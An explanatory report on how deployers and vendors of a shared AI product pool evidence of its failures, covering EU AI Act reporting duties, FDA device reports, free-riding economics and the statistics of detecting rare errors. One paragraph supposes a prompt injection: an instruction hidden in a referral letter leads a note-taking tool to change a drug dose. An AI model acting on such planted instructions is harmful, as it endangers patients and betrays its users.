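# How organisations using the same AI product share evidence of its failures

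## Who learns of an AI product's failures, and who does not

Organisations share failure evidence when they tell one another what has gone wrong with an AI product they all use. A hospital, bank or city government that runs a commercial AI tool will occasionally see it make a mistake. Other customers of the same company may already have seen that mistake, or may see it later. If they hear about it, they can look for the fault in their own records and guard against it. In related schemes, companies in one sector exchange news of cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and US health providers can send confidential safety reports to patient safety organisations (PSOs).

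In this report, the vendor is the company that supplies an AI product and can change it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the product in its own work. A failure is an output or action of the product that is wrong or harmful in use, even if nobody gets hurt, and a near miss is a failure that somebody caught before it did harm. Failure evidence is anything that helps another deployer recognise the failure, such as a written report, a count, a test result or a page of logs.

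Vertical reporting is communication between deployers and the vendor or a regulator, in either direction, such as when a hospital complains to its supplier or a supplier warns its customers. Horizontal sharing is communication between deployers, directly or through a body that serves them.

In an invented case, forty hospitals use the same AI note-taker, which listens to a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's record. Each hospital produces about 10,000 notes a month with it, and roughly one note in 50,000 gives a wrong drug dose. This tends to happen when doctor and patient discuss both an old dose and a new one, and the draft gives the old one as current. The forty hospitals together get about eight wrong doses a month, but a single hospital gets one about every five months.

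### One wrong dose, followed outward

Suppose a doctor at one of these hospitals cuts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from 5 mg a day to 3 mg, but the draft note lists 5 mg. The doctor is supposed to read the draft before signing it. A doctor who spots the error corrects it in a few seconds, and probably nobody else will ever hear of the near miss, because the corrected note looks like every other note. A doctor who misses the error signs the note, and the wrong dose is then recorded under the doctor's name. When a pharmacist calls about the dose, the doctor may well put the error down to a slip of the tongue rather than to the product.

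Software is unlikely to catch what the doctor missed, because five milligrams is an ordinary dose of warfarin and only the conversation shows that it is wrong for this patient. Even in generative AI cloud services, which suit automatic monitoring far better, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents, according to an analysis cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

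If the pharmacist does trace the error back to the draft and files an incident form, the hospital's safety team has one medication error to investigate, on a form that may have no box for the AI tool. Nothing about a single case marks it as a product fault, so a team with more serious incidents to investigate can reasonably remind staff to read their drafts and close the file. Meanwhile, the IT help desk may have a complaint about the same tool from another ward, but the safety team never checks there. If nobody kept the recording or the original draft, the hospital can check the note only against the doctor's memory.

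If the hospital does write to the vendor, its report goes into a support queue. The vendor is the only company that could hear from all forty hospitals, and it may hold logs that they lack, but it can only count the failures they report. An engineer who cannot reproduce the fault may attribute it to user error, when the product may have changed since or the hospital's configuration (its model version, settings, instructions, connected data and workflow) may differ from the engineer's. If the engineer does find the cause and fixes it in the next update, that protects future patients but does not correct the wrong doses already in records at the other thirty-nine hospitals.

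Regulators learn of failures late, if at all, because most reporting rules apply only after harm has happened, and often only when it is very serious. California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, makes developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A wrong warfarin dose falls far below that threshold. Some proposals are broader. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue for adverse event reporting, which would let governments monitor the harm that AI does after release. That would be much better than no reporting, but the reports would still go to governments and not to other organisations using the same product.

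The other thirty-nine hospitals can receive a vendor's notice or a regulator's warning only if somebody noticed the failure and wrote it down, their hospital reported it, and the vendor or regulator took it seriously and chose to tell people. Otherwise, they find out when it happens to them. A pharmacist who knows a colleague at another hospital can bypass this process with a phone call.

### What the EU AI Act requires

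The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this chain into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system in line with the instructions of the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider". They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. Deployers of a note-taker that runs on the vendor's servers may control very few of its logs. According to the Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data that deployers may supply, so that they can check that it still complies with the Act. Article 72 does not require providers to share the results with their customers.

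Article 26(5) and Article 73 set out the duties to report problems. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 73 in full. In the table below, a market surveillance authority is the national regulator that polices products on the market.

| Article | Who informs | Whom | On what occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26(5) | Deployer | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | The deployer has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also suspend use |
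| 26(5) | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authorities | The deployer has identified a serious incident |
| 73 | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | A serious incident: within 15 days, 10 if someone died, 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 73(11) | National authority | European Commission | Any serious incident |

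The definition of "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. They point out that it requires harm to have occurred and so leaves out near misses. The dose that the pharmacist caught therefore does not count, and presumably neither does one that the patient took for a week without lasting effects.

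The other reporting duty in Article 26(5) is wider because it can apply before anyone is harmed. A series of near misses could be enough. But a hospital that reports on this ground must also stop using the tool, which is a lot to ask when someone caught the error. Hospitals will therefore probably be slow to conclude that they have "reason to consider" the tool a risk.

The provider's report also depends on the provider's judgement. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest by the end of the 15 days. It must then investigate and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

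The Act's drafters had patterns across customers in mind. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as, among other things, an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns early. But it is the authorities who would see these patterns, and only patterns of serious incidents. Deployers would hear of them later, through a recall, a warning or a notice from the provider. Article 20 of the Act requires a provider that corrects or withdraws a non-compliant system to tell deployers where applicable.

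None of these articles requires a deployer to tell other customers of the same product about its failures, and none forbids it. Article 26 does require employers to inform workers and their representatives before bringing in a high-risk system at work, and deployers to inform people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them.

As of December 2026, the duties on deployers do not yet apply, though they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and credit. It moved the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which the law firm Cooley says include medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone by name the chapter containing Articles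 72 and 73, but those articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start to apply on the same two dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives those dates for the incident-reporting duty.

The European Union regulation also exempts some older products. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors routinely replace the model inside a product, so how many products stay exempt will depend heavily on whether that counts as a significant change.

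This may not help the forty hospitals at all. A tool that drafts notes does not obviously fit any of the Annex III uses. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classing a system as high-risk, and its recitals exclude functions that solely assist users or add convenience. The note-taker could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. In that case, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves physical harm to a patient to the reporting rules for medical devices. The AI Act's duties fit a bank's credit-scoring tool or an employer's recruitment software much better.

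### Why public incident databases do not fill the gap

Anyone can look up AI failures in several public collections. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository take submissions from the public, and the OECD runs a monitor that scans reputable news media. Sidhu and colleagues say such databases reveal incidents that providers' own monitoring may not show, and put pressure on providers to keep up their standards.

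These databases mostly contain failures that were already public. The AIAAIC Repository counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public". The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm", so the warfarin note would qualify, but such a case is unlikely to reach it. Journalists don't hear about a number that a doctor quickly corrected, and a hospital that submitted the case would be publishing its own medication error. The database has tried to attract more reports with a leaderboard of submitters, which seems more likely to motivate volunteers who read the news than hospital safety teams. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely track them to detect problems.

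Another weakness is counting. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a database should record one incident or many when the same failure recurs, or when one model does harm in many separate deployments. The choice hardly matters to a newspaper reader, but it matters a great deal to the thirty-nine other hospitals, because a wrong dose at one hospital looks like an isolated mistake, while the same error at nine suggests a fault in the product.

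### Failure evidence and cyber threat information

Organisations already share cyber threat information with one another, often quickly and in large amounts. This information describes an attacker's activity, such as the addresses an intruder connects from, the fingerprint of a malicious file, or the wording of a fraudulent email. But the note-taker got the dose wrong in normal use, with no attacker involved, for a customer who had followed the instructions.

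A report of an AI product's failure also takes more work to act on. A bank that receives the address of a hostile server can block it within minutes, without knowing much about the bank that sent it. A hospital that hears about the warfarin note has to work out whether its own configuration produces the same error, and then search old records for wrong doses that look normal. Banks also needn't worry about offending a criminal gang, whereas all forty hospitals have contracts with the note-taker's vendor and may soon need its help.

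Some cases involve both threat information and failure evidence. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the note-taker follows it and changes a dose. The letter's origin is threat information, which a security team would know how to use. The case is also failure evidence because it shows that the tool follows instructions it finds in letters, a flaw that remains after the police have caught the sender.

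## Why vendors and deployers keep failures to themselves

If the note-taker's vendor and its forty hospitals pooled what they know, they would probably find the wrong-dose fault fairly quickly. The vendor has complaints from all forty, along with usage data such as how many notes each hospital produces, which version of the model wrote them and perhaps how heavily doctors edit the drafts. But it rarely learns what happened to the patient. Each hospital can find that out from the pharmacist's call or the next blood test, but only for its own patients.

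Vendors and deployers are also unaware of some failures. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Such controls are worth having, but they can leave a vendor unable to examine evidence of a failure that it already holds. Hospitals also miss many errors. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who runs a human-factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient.

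### The vendor's reasons

When a vendor warns all forty hospitals about the wrong doses, most of them learn of a problem they had not noticed. Some will ask for a discount or put off renewing, and rival salespeople will tell prospective customers. The warning is also a dated record of what the vendor knew, which an injured patient's lawyer could use as evidence. To fix the product, engineers have to find the cause and produce a new version, which may introduce other errors, and a recall stops the income from the product while they work.

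The vendor may also honestly doubt that the product was at fault, since a doctor signed the note. Such doubt is often reasonable, but it also gives a company that would rather not find a fault a respectable reason not to look for one.

Contracts can reduce vendors' fear of lawsuits. Ratwani says that vendors of electronic health records typically have a "hold-harmless" clause that leaves the health provider liable, and that something similar is happening with AI. This protection makes it less risky for a vendor to admit a fault, but it also gives the vendor less reason to look for one.

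But legal duties, contract renewals and the risk of being found out give vendors reasons to disclose failures. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. A vendor that wants a hospital to renew for five years needs a product that works, and the hospital may trust the vendor more if it hears of a fault and the fix in the same message. If hospitals learn of the fault from one another, the vendor has to explain its silence as well as the fault.

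Investors do not seem to punish vendors for keeping quiet about failures. According to a summary of research by Telang on software security flaws, vendors lose market value when a flaw becomes public, but they lose no more when a third party announces it than when they announce it themselves. On that evidence, a company does best to fix the flaw in a new version without mentioning it. This is even easier for a vendor that runs its AI product on its own servers, because it can replace the model overnight without customers installing anything. Customers might be less forgiving than investors if they found out.

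### Late and missing reports

Medical devices show how far a legal duty overcomes these motives. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to send a report to the FDA's database, which is called MAUDE. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, took the reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. For each one they compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

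| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes reports without a usable date. Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) were late, and two-thirds of those late reports took more than six months. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports, so not every company behaves this way. But reports were late more often for the riskiest class of devices (22.4% of dated reports) than for the safest (6.9%).

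The study could not establish why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone. It relied on the manufacturers' own dates and could not count reports that were never filed, so the companies' true record is probably worse than the table shows.

Few reports exist for AI medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to only 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of these reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Two products dominated the reports, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose. These products may have been unusually faulty, or their makers may have been unusually conscientious about reporting. MAUDE cannot be used to tell which, because it does not record how often people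 use each device. A vendor that reports diligently can therefore look like the worst in its field, which gives vendors little encouragement to report.

The reports that do arrive leave out a lot. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these devices, 43 had been recalled. They found no MAUDE report for 29 of the 43, and nothing in either source for 22. They matched records by name, so they may have missed some, and a manufacturer can discover a fault in its own tests before anything reportable happens. Even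 so, a hospital that had searched these public records would have found nothing for about half of the devices that were later recalled.

Only 4% of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning described near misses, according to an analysis cited in the review *From model failure to system harm*. Anyone studying reports on these devices also has to find them by hand, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, because the standard naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI.

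All of this concerns products the FDA regulates as medical devices. Ratwani points out that no federal structure exists to vet the safety of many newer AI tools in hospitals, so the public record of an AI note-taker's mistakes is probably even thinner.

### The vendors' reply

Vendors can reasonably answer that they see more than anyone else and that raw complaints are often wrong. The reports that Babic and colleagues read support this. One user of the glucose app had used an expired cartridge of test strips. A false negative on a heart scan went into MAUDE as an injury, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software. The only two reported deaths in the set were of people who used the glucose app, and neither had any apparent connection with it. When the app's maker asked for more details of other cases, one user refused to help and another never replied.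 If a vendor forwarded every such complaint to every customer, customers would soon stop reading them.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how hard it can be for a vendor to recognise failures in its own product. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026 the company made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming tool. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

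One of the three was a bug that meant the tool kept discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It passed several code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The company says the fixes were possible because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online.

A vendor with data from every customer may still depend on a few customers who can show it exactly what went wrong. Programmers quickly notice and publicly complain when a tool they use all day starts losing earlier context, but doctors are much less likely to notice a wrong dose of warfarin that looks normal. Because complaints can be unreliable, a vendor has good reason to check them before warning everybody, but that doesn't justify keeping quiet about a fault it has confirmed.

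### The deployer's reasons

A hospital that tells its peers about a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note is admitting that one of its doctors signed the note. If the patient sues, the report may help the patient's case. The hospital also depends on the vendor, which may hold years of its notes and will set the price of the next contract. Some contracts contain gag clauses, which stop customers from discussing the product's faults with others. If a hold-harmless clause leaves the liability with the hospital, publicity is riskier for the hospital than for the vendor.

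Reporting also takes time. Somebody has to find the draft and the recording, note the configuration, remove the patient's details and get the lawyers to agree, all for a case that the hospital has already dealt with. Often nobody starts a report. Babic and colleagues imagine an AI tool for sorting emergency patients that doctors find useless. The doctors ignore it, and nobody thinks to report the problem.

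Surveys suggest that medical staff often don't report harmful events involving medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimated that about 45% of health professionals had come across such an event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, whose results varied widely, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to underreporting.

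Some hospitals are trying to make reporting easier. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its patient safety forms for cases that involve AI, and has opened an inbox for lesser problems. MedStar has a similar option on its forms, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff often do not connect a problem with the AI. These measures help a hospital learn about its own failures, but they don't give it a reason to share them with other organisations.

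Even without the risk of embarrassment, lawsuits or angry vendors, hospitals would have a motive to keep failures to themselves, because each benefits from the others' reports whether or not it writes any itself. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it most closely in computer security.

### Two economic models of sharing

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Firm A chooses its spending *x* to minimise its total expected cost, *P* × *L* + *x*, where *L* is its loss from a breach and *P* is the probability of one. Its own spending lowers *P*, and so does whatever part of firm B's spending B shares with it. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out competition, so neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. Sharing also has no direct cost.

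In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared security knowledge replaces a dollar of the receiver's own spending. Suppose that each firm would spend 10 if it were alone, and can share either half of what it knows or nothing. Solving the model's equations then gives this:

| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares half** | A spends 6.7, B spends 6.7 | A spends 10, B spends 5 |
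| **A shares nothing** | A spends 5, B spends 10 | A spends 10, B spends 10 |

Both firms are equally secure in all four cases, so only their spending differs. If both share, each spends a third less than if neither does. But if B shares, A can cut its spending further, from 6.7 to 5, by withholding its own information. B then receives nothing and has to spend more, and A benefits from half of that larger amount. If B shares nothing, A gains nothing by sharing. B faces the same choice, and Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves will share nothing, even though enforced sharing would make both better off.

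Enforced sharing always lowers total costs in this model, but it does not always improve security. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

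Most later models give the same result on free-riding, according to the literature review in *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023). *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models any number of firms and adds a direct cost of disclosure, such as lost sales. If the firms interact only once, again none of them shares information.

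Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including competition in their model. Two rivals first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if the information leaks. But sharing also gives customers more confidence in the rival that receives the information, which raises the rival's sales and gives it less reason to cut prices. Both firms therefore have a selfish reason to share.

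In this model the firms share some information but never all of it, largely because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first disclosures bring more benefit than harm and the last ones more harm than benefit. When one firm shares more, the other usually does too. Large firms share more than small ones and, more surprisingly, close rivals share more than distant ones, because close rivals have more to gain from avoiding a price war. Firms still share less than would be best for society. If sharing reduces the other firm's sales instead of raising them, neither firm shares anything.

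Neither model includes a vendor, and both concern firms' defences against attackers rather than faults in a product they have all bought. The main worry in Gordon and colleagues' model applies readily to testing. A hospital that expects others to test the note-taker has less reason to test it, and if all forty think this way, nobody tests it. The worry applies less well to reports of failures that have already happened. A hospital that hears about the wrong doses has to go through its old records, so the report adds to its work and is unlikely to tempt it to do less.

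The optimistic part of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which sharing increases demand, applies poorly here. Hardly any patient will choose a hospital because other hospitals send it reports about its note-taking software, and without that demand hospitals have little to gain from sharing. The fear of leaks is just as real, though. Hospitals in different cities have few customers to lose to one another, but banks that use the same credit-scoring product compete directly, so they have more reason to worry about what the others could learn from a report.

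### What a single report costs and earns

Suppose that a report on the wrong doses leaves the hospital that writes it 10 units worse off and each of the other 39 hospitals 2 units better off. The others gain 78 between them, so the group as a whole gains 68, but the hospital that wrote the report would have done better to say nothing.

Suppose that every hospital writes one such report a year. Each spends 10 and receives 78, so each comes out 68 ahead. But a hospital that skips its own report still receives the 78 and keeps the 10. It is 10 better off staying silent, however many of the others report.

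Of the 10, 4 is for staff time and 6 is for the risk that somebody recognises the hospital and embarrasses it, sues it or makes its next contract negotiation difficult. The split is invented, but separating the two is useful because different remedies reduce each one.

### Which remedies work

*Shall we collaborate?* (2016) describes two answers to free-riding from earlier research, which are to show members what they gain from reciprocity or to make sharing compulsory. Reciprocity looks very strong on paper. If the others cut off any hospital that keeps quiet, it saves 10 once and then loses 68 every year. It has to be a group arrangement, though, because two hospitals that trade reports worth 2 at a cost of 10 are both wasting their time. A report must reach more than five others before it is worth the trouble. (A phone call between two pharmacists can still make sense, since it costs almost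 nothing.)

It is hard to tell which members are withholding failures. A hospital may well not notice its few wrong doses, so a year without reports does not show whether it is hiding any. *Using Private and Public Assessments* looks at repeated sharing in which firms can rate one another's conduct. Such ratings are only as good as the members' ability to tell a hospital that hides its failures from one that has not found any.

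Anonymity addresses only the 6, so even if it worked perfectly, the author of a report would still lose 4. Nobody can ask an anonymous author questions or credit it for contributing, which undermines reciprocity. It is better for a central body to know who wrote the report and remove the name before passing it on, but members then have to trust that body. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a US centre for reporting security flaws, after claiming in 2003 that CERT had passed its information to third parties. A hospital with an unusual configuration may also be easy to recognise without its name.

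Membership conditions let members see other people's reports only if they contribute. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compares security networks with file-sharing networks, where some users download without uploading, and argues that the quality of contributions matters as well as participation. A hospital that must file one report a year to see other hospitals' reports will file one, but it may be about something as minor as a misspelt street name. A quota is also unfair to a hospital that has had no failures. A better condition would be work that every member can do, such as comparing 200 drafts a month with the recordings and reporting the result even when nothing is wrong. That work is easy to verify, and requiring it from everyone keeps hospitals from waiting for one another to test.

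Paid analysts can take over most of the work of reporting. Suppose the hospital only has to send the draft and a short description, which takes 1 unit of work, and an analyst employed by the network does the other 3. Split forty ways, the analyst's work costs each member less than 0.1. If the analyst also keeps the hospital's name confidential, the hospital's total cost falls from 10 to little more than 1. The analyst can then tell the hospital whether anyone else has seen the same error, and that answer could easily be worth more than 1, so the hospital has its own reason to report. Members may try to avoid paying for the analysts, but the network can spot an unpaid fee much more easily than an unwritten report, and it can exclude any member who owes one.

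The network could also pay authors directly. Giving the author 10 would cost the other 39 hospitals about 0.26 each, for a report worth 2 to each of them. Payment could, however, bring a flood of reports written for the money. Gordon and colleagues proposed a cleverer scheme, in which each member pays for the losses the others actually suffer and receives a fixed sum equal to the losses those others would expect if everybody shared fully and spent the right amount. Each member then has the same interest as the whole group. But the organiser must know how likely each member is to suffer a loss and how large it would be, and nobody knows that for wrong doses in notes that look normal.

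Compulsory reporting penalises organisations that stay silent. If an inspector has a one-in-twenty chance of discovering an unreported failure, the fine must be more than 200 to outweigh a saving of 10 from not reporting it. Even then, the law can only compel reports of failures that somebody has recognised, and it cannot easily make those reports useful. Device manufacturers must report by a legal deadline, yet MAUDE still contains hundreds of thousands of late reports, and hundreds of its reports on AI devices omit where the event happened. Compulsion seems to work best for events that are hard to hide. In figures from BMJ Group, about 7% of reports of deaths were late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions.

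## What pooled reports can reveal: the statistics of rare failures

Suppose the forty hospitals also use an AI tool that drafts discharge letters, and that one letter in 20,000 leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. Each hospital produces 2,000 of these letters a month. The capture rate, the share of failures that someone notices and reports, is 10%. We can use these invented figures to work out how long a hospital would take to suspect the tool.

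The expected number of reports is the number of uses (*n*) times the failure rate (*p*) times the capture rate (*r*). One hospital produces 24,000 letters a year, so it can expect 24,000 × 1/20,000 × 0.1 = 0.12 reports. The actual number varies by chance. It roughly follows a Poisson distribution when there are many uses, each with a small and independent chance of producing a report. The chance of at least three reports is then 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2), where *m* = *npr*. Three is a sensible minimum for suspecting a pattern, because a safety team can easily dismiss one or two missing allergies as carelessness or coincidence.

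| Hospitals pooling reports | Capture rate | Expected reports in a year | Chance of three or more | Average wait for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.03% | 25 years |
| 1 | 100% | 1.2 | 12% | 2.5 years |
| 40 | 10% | 4.8 | 86% | 7.5 months |
| 40 | 2% | 0.96 | 7% | about 3 years |

Forty hospitals that each catch one in ten omissions would probably see three between them in a year, while one hospital that caught every omission probably would not. But pooling cannot make up for very poor reporting, because *n* and *r* count equally in the formula. Forty hospitals with a capture rate of 2% do no better than eight with a rate of 10%.

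A hospital that tested the tool on 1,000 old cases before buying it would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one omission. Vendors can test more, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day. It also notes that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause the bad behaviour.

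If the letters follow that pattern, most never go wrong and a few kinds go wrong often, perhaps those for patients whose allergy was discovered halfway through their stay. One good example is then very useful, because a hospital that receives it can run twenty similar cases in an afternoon instead of waiting 25 years.

### When only some configurations fail

The 86% figure applies only if all forty hospitals have the fault. If it arises only in a configuration that eight of them use, in which the tool reads allergies from an older records system, those eight would average 0.96 reports a year between them and the other thirty-two would produce none. The chance of three or more reports in a year would then fall to about 7%.

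Recording the configuration on each report makes the few reports that arrive more informative, though it cannot raise the 7% because it does not produce any more of them. Suppose the forty hospitals use five configurations, with eight hospitals on each. If the fault affected all five equally, three reports would come from the same configuration only about 4% of the time, so three matching reports are a good reason to investigate that configuration first. Investigators who didn't know the configurations would average the fault over all 960,000 letters and estimate a rate of about one in 100,000. That estimate would be a fifth of the true rate at the eight affected hospitals and would needlessly worry the others.

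An average hid a problem this way in hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. Across all the applications, no racial group fell below that line. But about 11% of the positions the researchers could test individually showed a statistically significant shortfall for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The vendor trained its models on each client's own employees, so the overall figure averaged over hundreds of different models.

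A single employer has the opposite problem, because it sees only its own configuration. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) used data from many firms on one AI hiring platform. A firm can learn from its own records which parts of the assessment predict that a recruit will stay, but it cannot tell whether the same parts do so at other firms. A hospital that finds an allergy missing likewise cannot tell whether the tool or its own records system caused the omission.

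A network can divide its reports too finely. If it counts every hospital as a separate configuration, each is back to 0.12 reports a year. Drug regulators face the same choice when they split side-effect reports by age or country. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that such splitting clearly improves detection in large international databases but may not in small ones. A network of forty hospitals should probably record the configuration on every report, look for patterns in all the reports together, and only then check whether the reports behind any suspicious pattern share a configuration.

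### What a clean record proves

Nearly nine in ten hospitals will have no reports in the year, and many will conclude that the tool is fine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for such records. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The rule works because the chance of *n* cases without a failure, with a failure rate of *p*, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

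After 24,000 letters without a failure, a hospital can rule out a failure rate above one in 8,000. That doesn't help here because the true rate is one in 20,000. Forty hospitals with 960,000 letters between them and no failures could rule out a rate above one in 320,000.

But the rule assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If the hospitals capture only a fraction *r* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*nr*). When *r* is a tenth, that is one in 800 for a single hospital and one in 32,000 for all forty. If nobody compares the letters with the patients' records, *r* is close to zero, and even a million letters without a complaint are almost no evidence that failures are rare.

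The rule also requires independent cases and a constant failure rate, as the textbook *Statistics for Business* notes. AI vendors often break the second condition. If the vendor replaces the model at the start of December, only December's 2,000 letters provide evidence about the new one. Even if the hospital catches every failure, it can then rule out only a rate above one in 667.

Hospitals can avoid guessing the capture rate by checking a fixed number of letters. If each of the forty compares 200 letters a month with the patients' records, they check 96,000 a year between them. That is a tenth of all their letters, so they should find about 4.8 omissions, the same number as with a 10% capture rate. Because they know how many letters they checked, finding none would be evidence of a lower omission rate. At three minutes a letter, each hospital would spend 120 hours a year on this. That is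 a lot of staff time, but checking letters is a much better use of it than reminding staff to be careful.

### Finding a signal without knowing total use

A network often won't know *n*, because members don't count their uses or the vendor doesn't share the figures. Drug regulators similarly receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug, so they investigate when one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on that drug.

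The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied to the UK's Yellow Card reports. It is the share of a product's reports that concern a given problem, divided by the same share for all other products. Suppose a network has 1,700 reports on AI products:

| | Omitted allergy | Other failures | All reports |
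|---|---|---|---|
| **Letter-drafting tool** | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| **Other AI products** | 30 | 1,470 | 1,500 |

Omitted allergies make up 12 of the 200 reports on the letter tool (6%) and 30 of the 1,500 reports on other products (2%), so the PRR is 3. If the share for the letter tool had also been 2%, it would have had 4 such reports.

The 6% does not depend on total use. If hospitals used the letter tool twice as much, they would send in about twice as many reports of every kind about it, and the share would stay the same. The capture rate does not affect the share either, as long as staff are equally likely to report each kind of failure.

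The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common set of thresholds: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance. The letter tool passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 10. It also passes another common test, which requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval wholly above 1. Its interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.8.

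The European Medicines Agency says methods of this kind have detected many side effects earlier than other methods in use, though not every type of side effect. It recommends them for databases with too many reports for anyone to read one by one. A new network with only 200 reports should read each of them instead.

### How the ratio misleads

Because the PRR ignores total use, it cannot measure how safe a product is. A tool that makes every kind of mistake three times as often as its rivals has the same mix of reports as they do, and so a PRR of 1. The total number of reports doesn't measure safety either, as the MAUDE figures showed. The FDA warns users of its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which combines its reporting databases, that they cannot use it to work out how often an event occurs.

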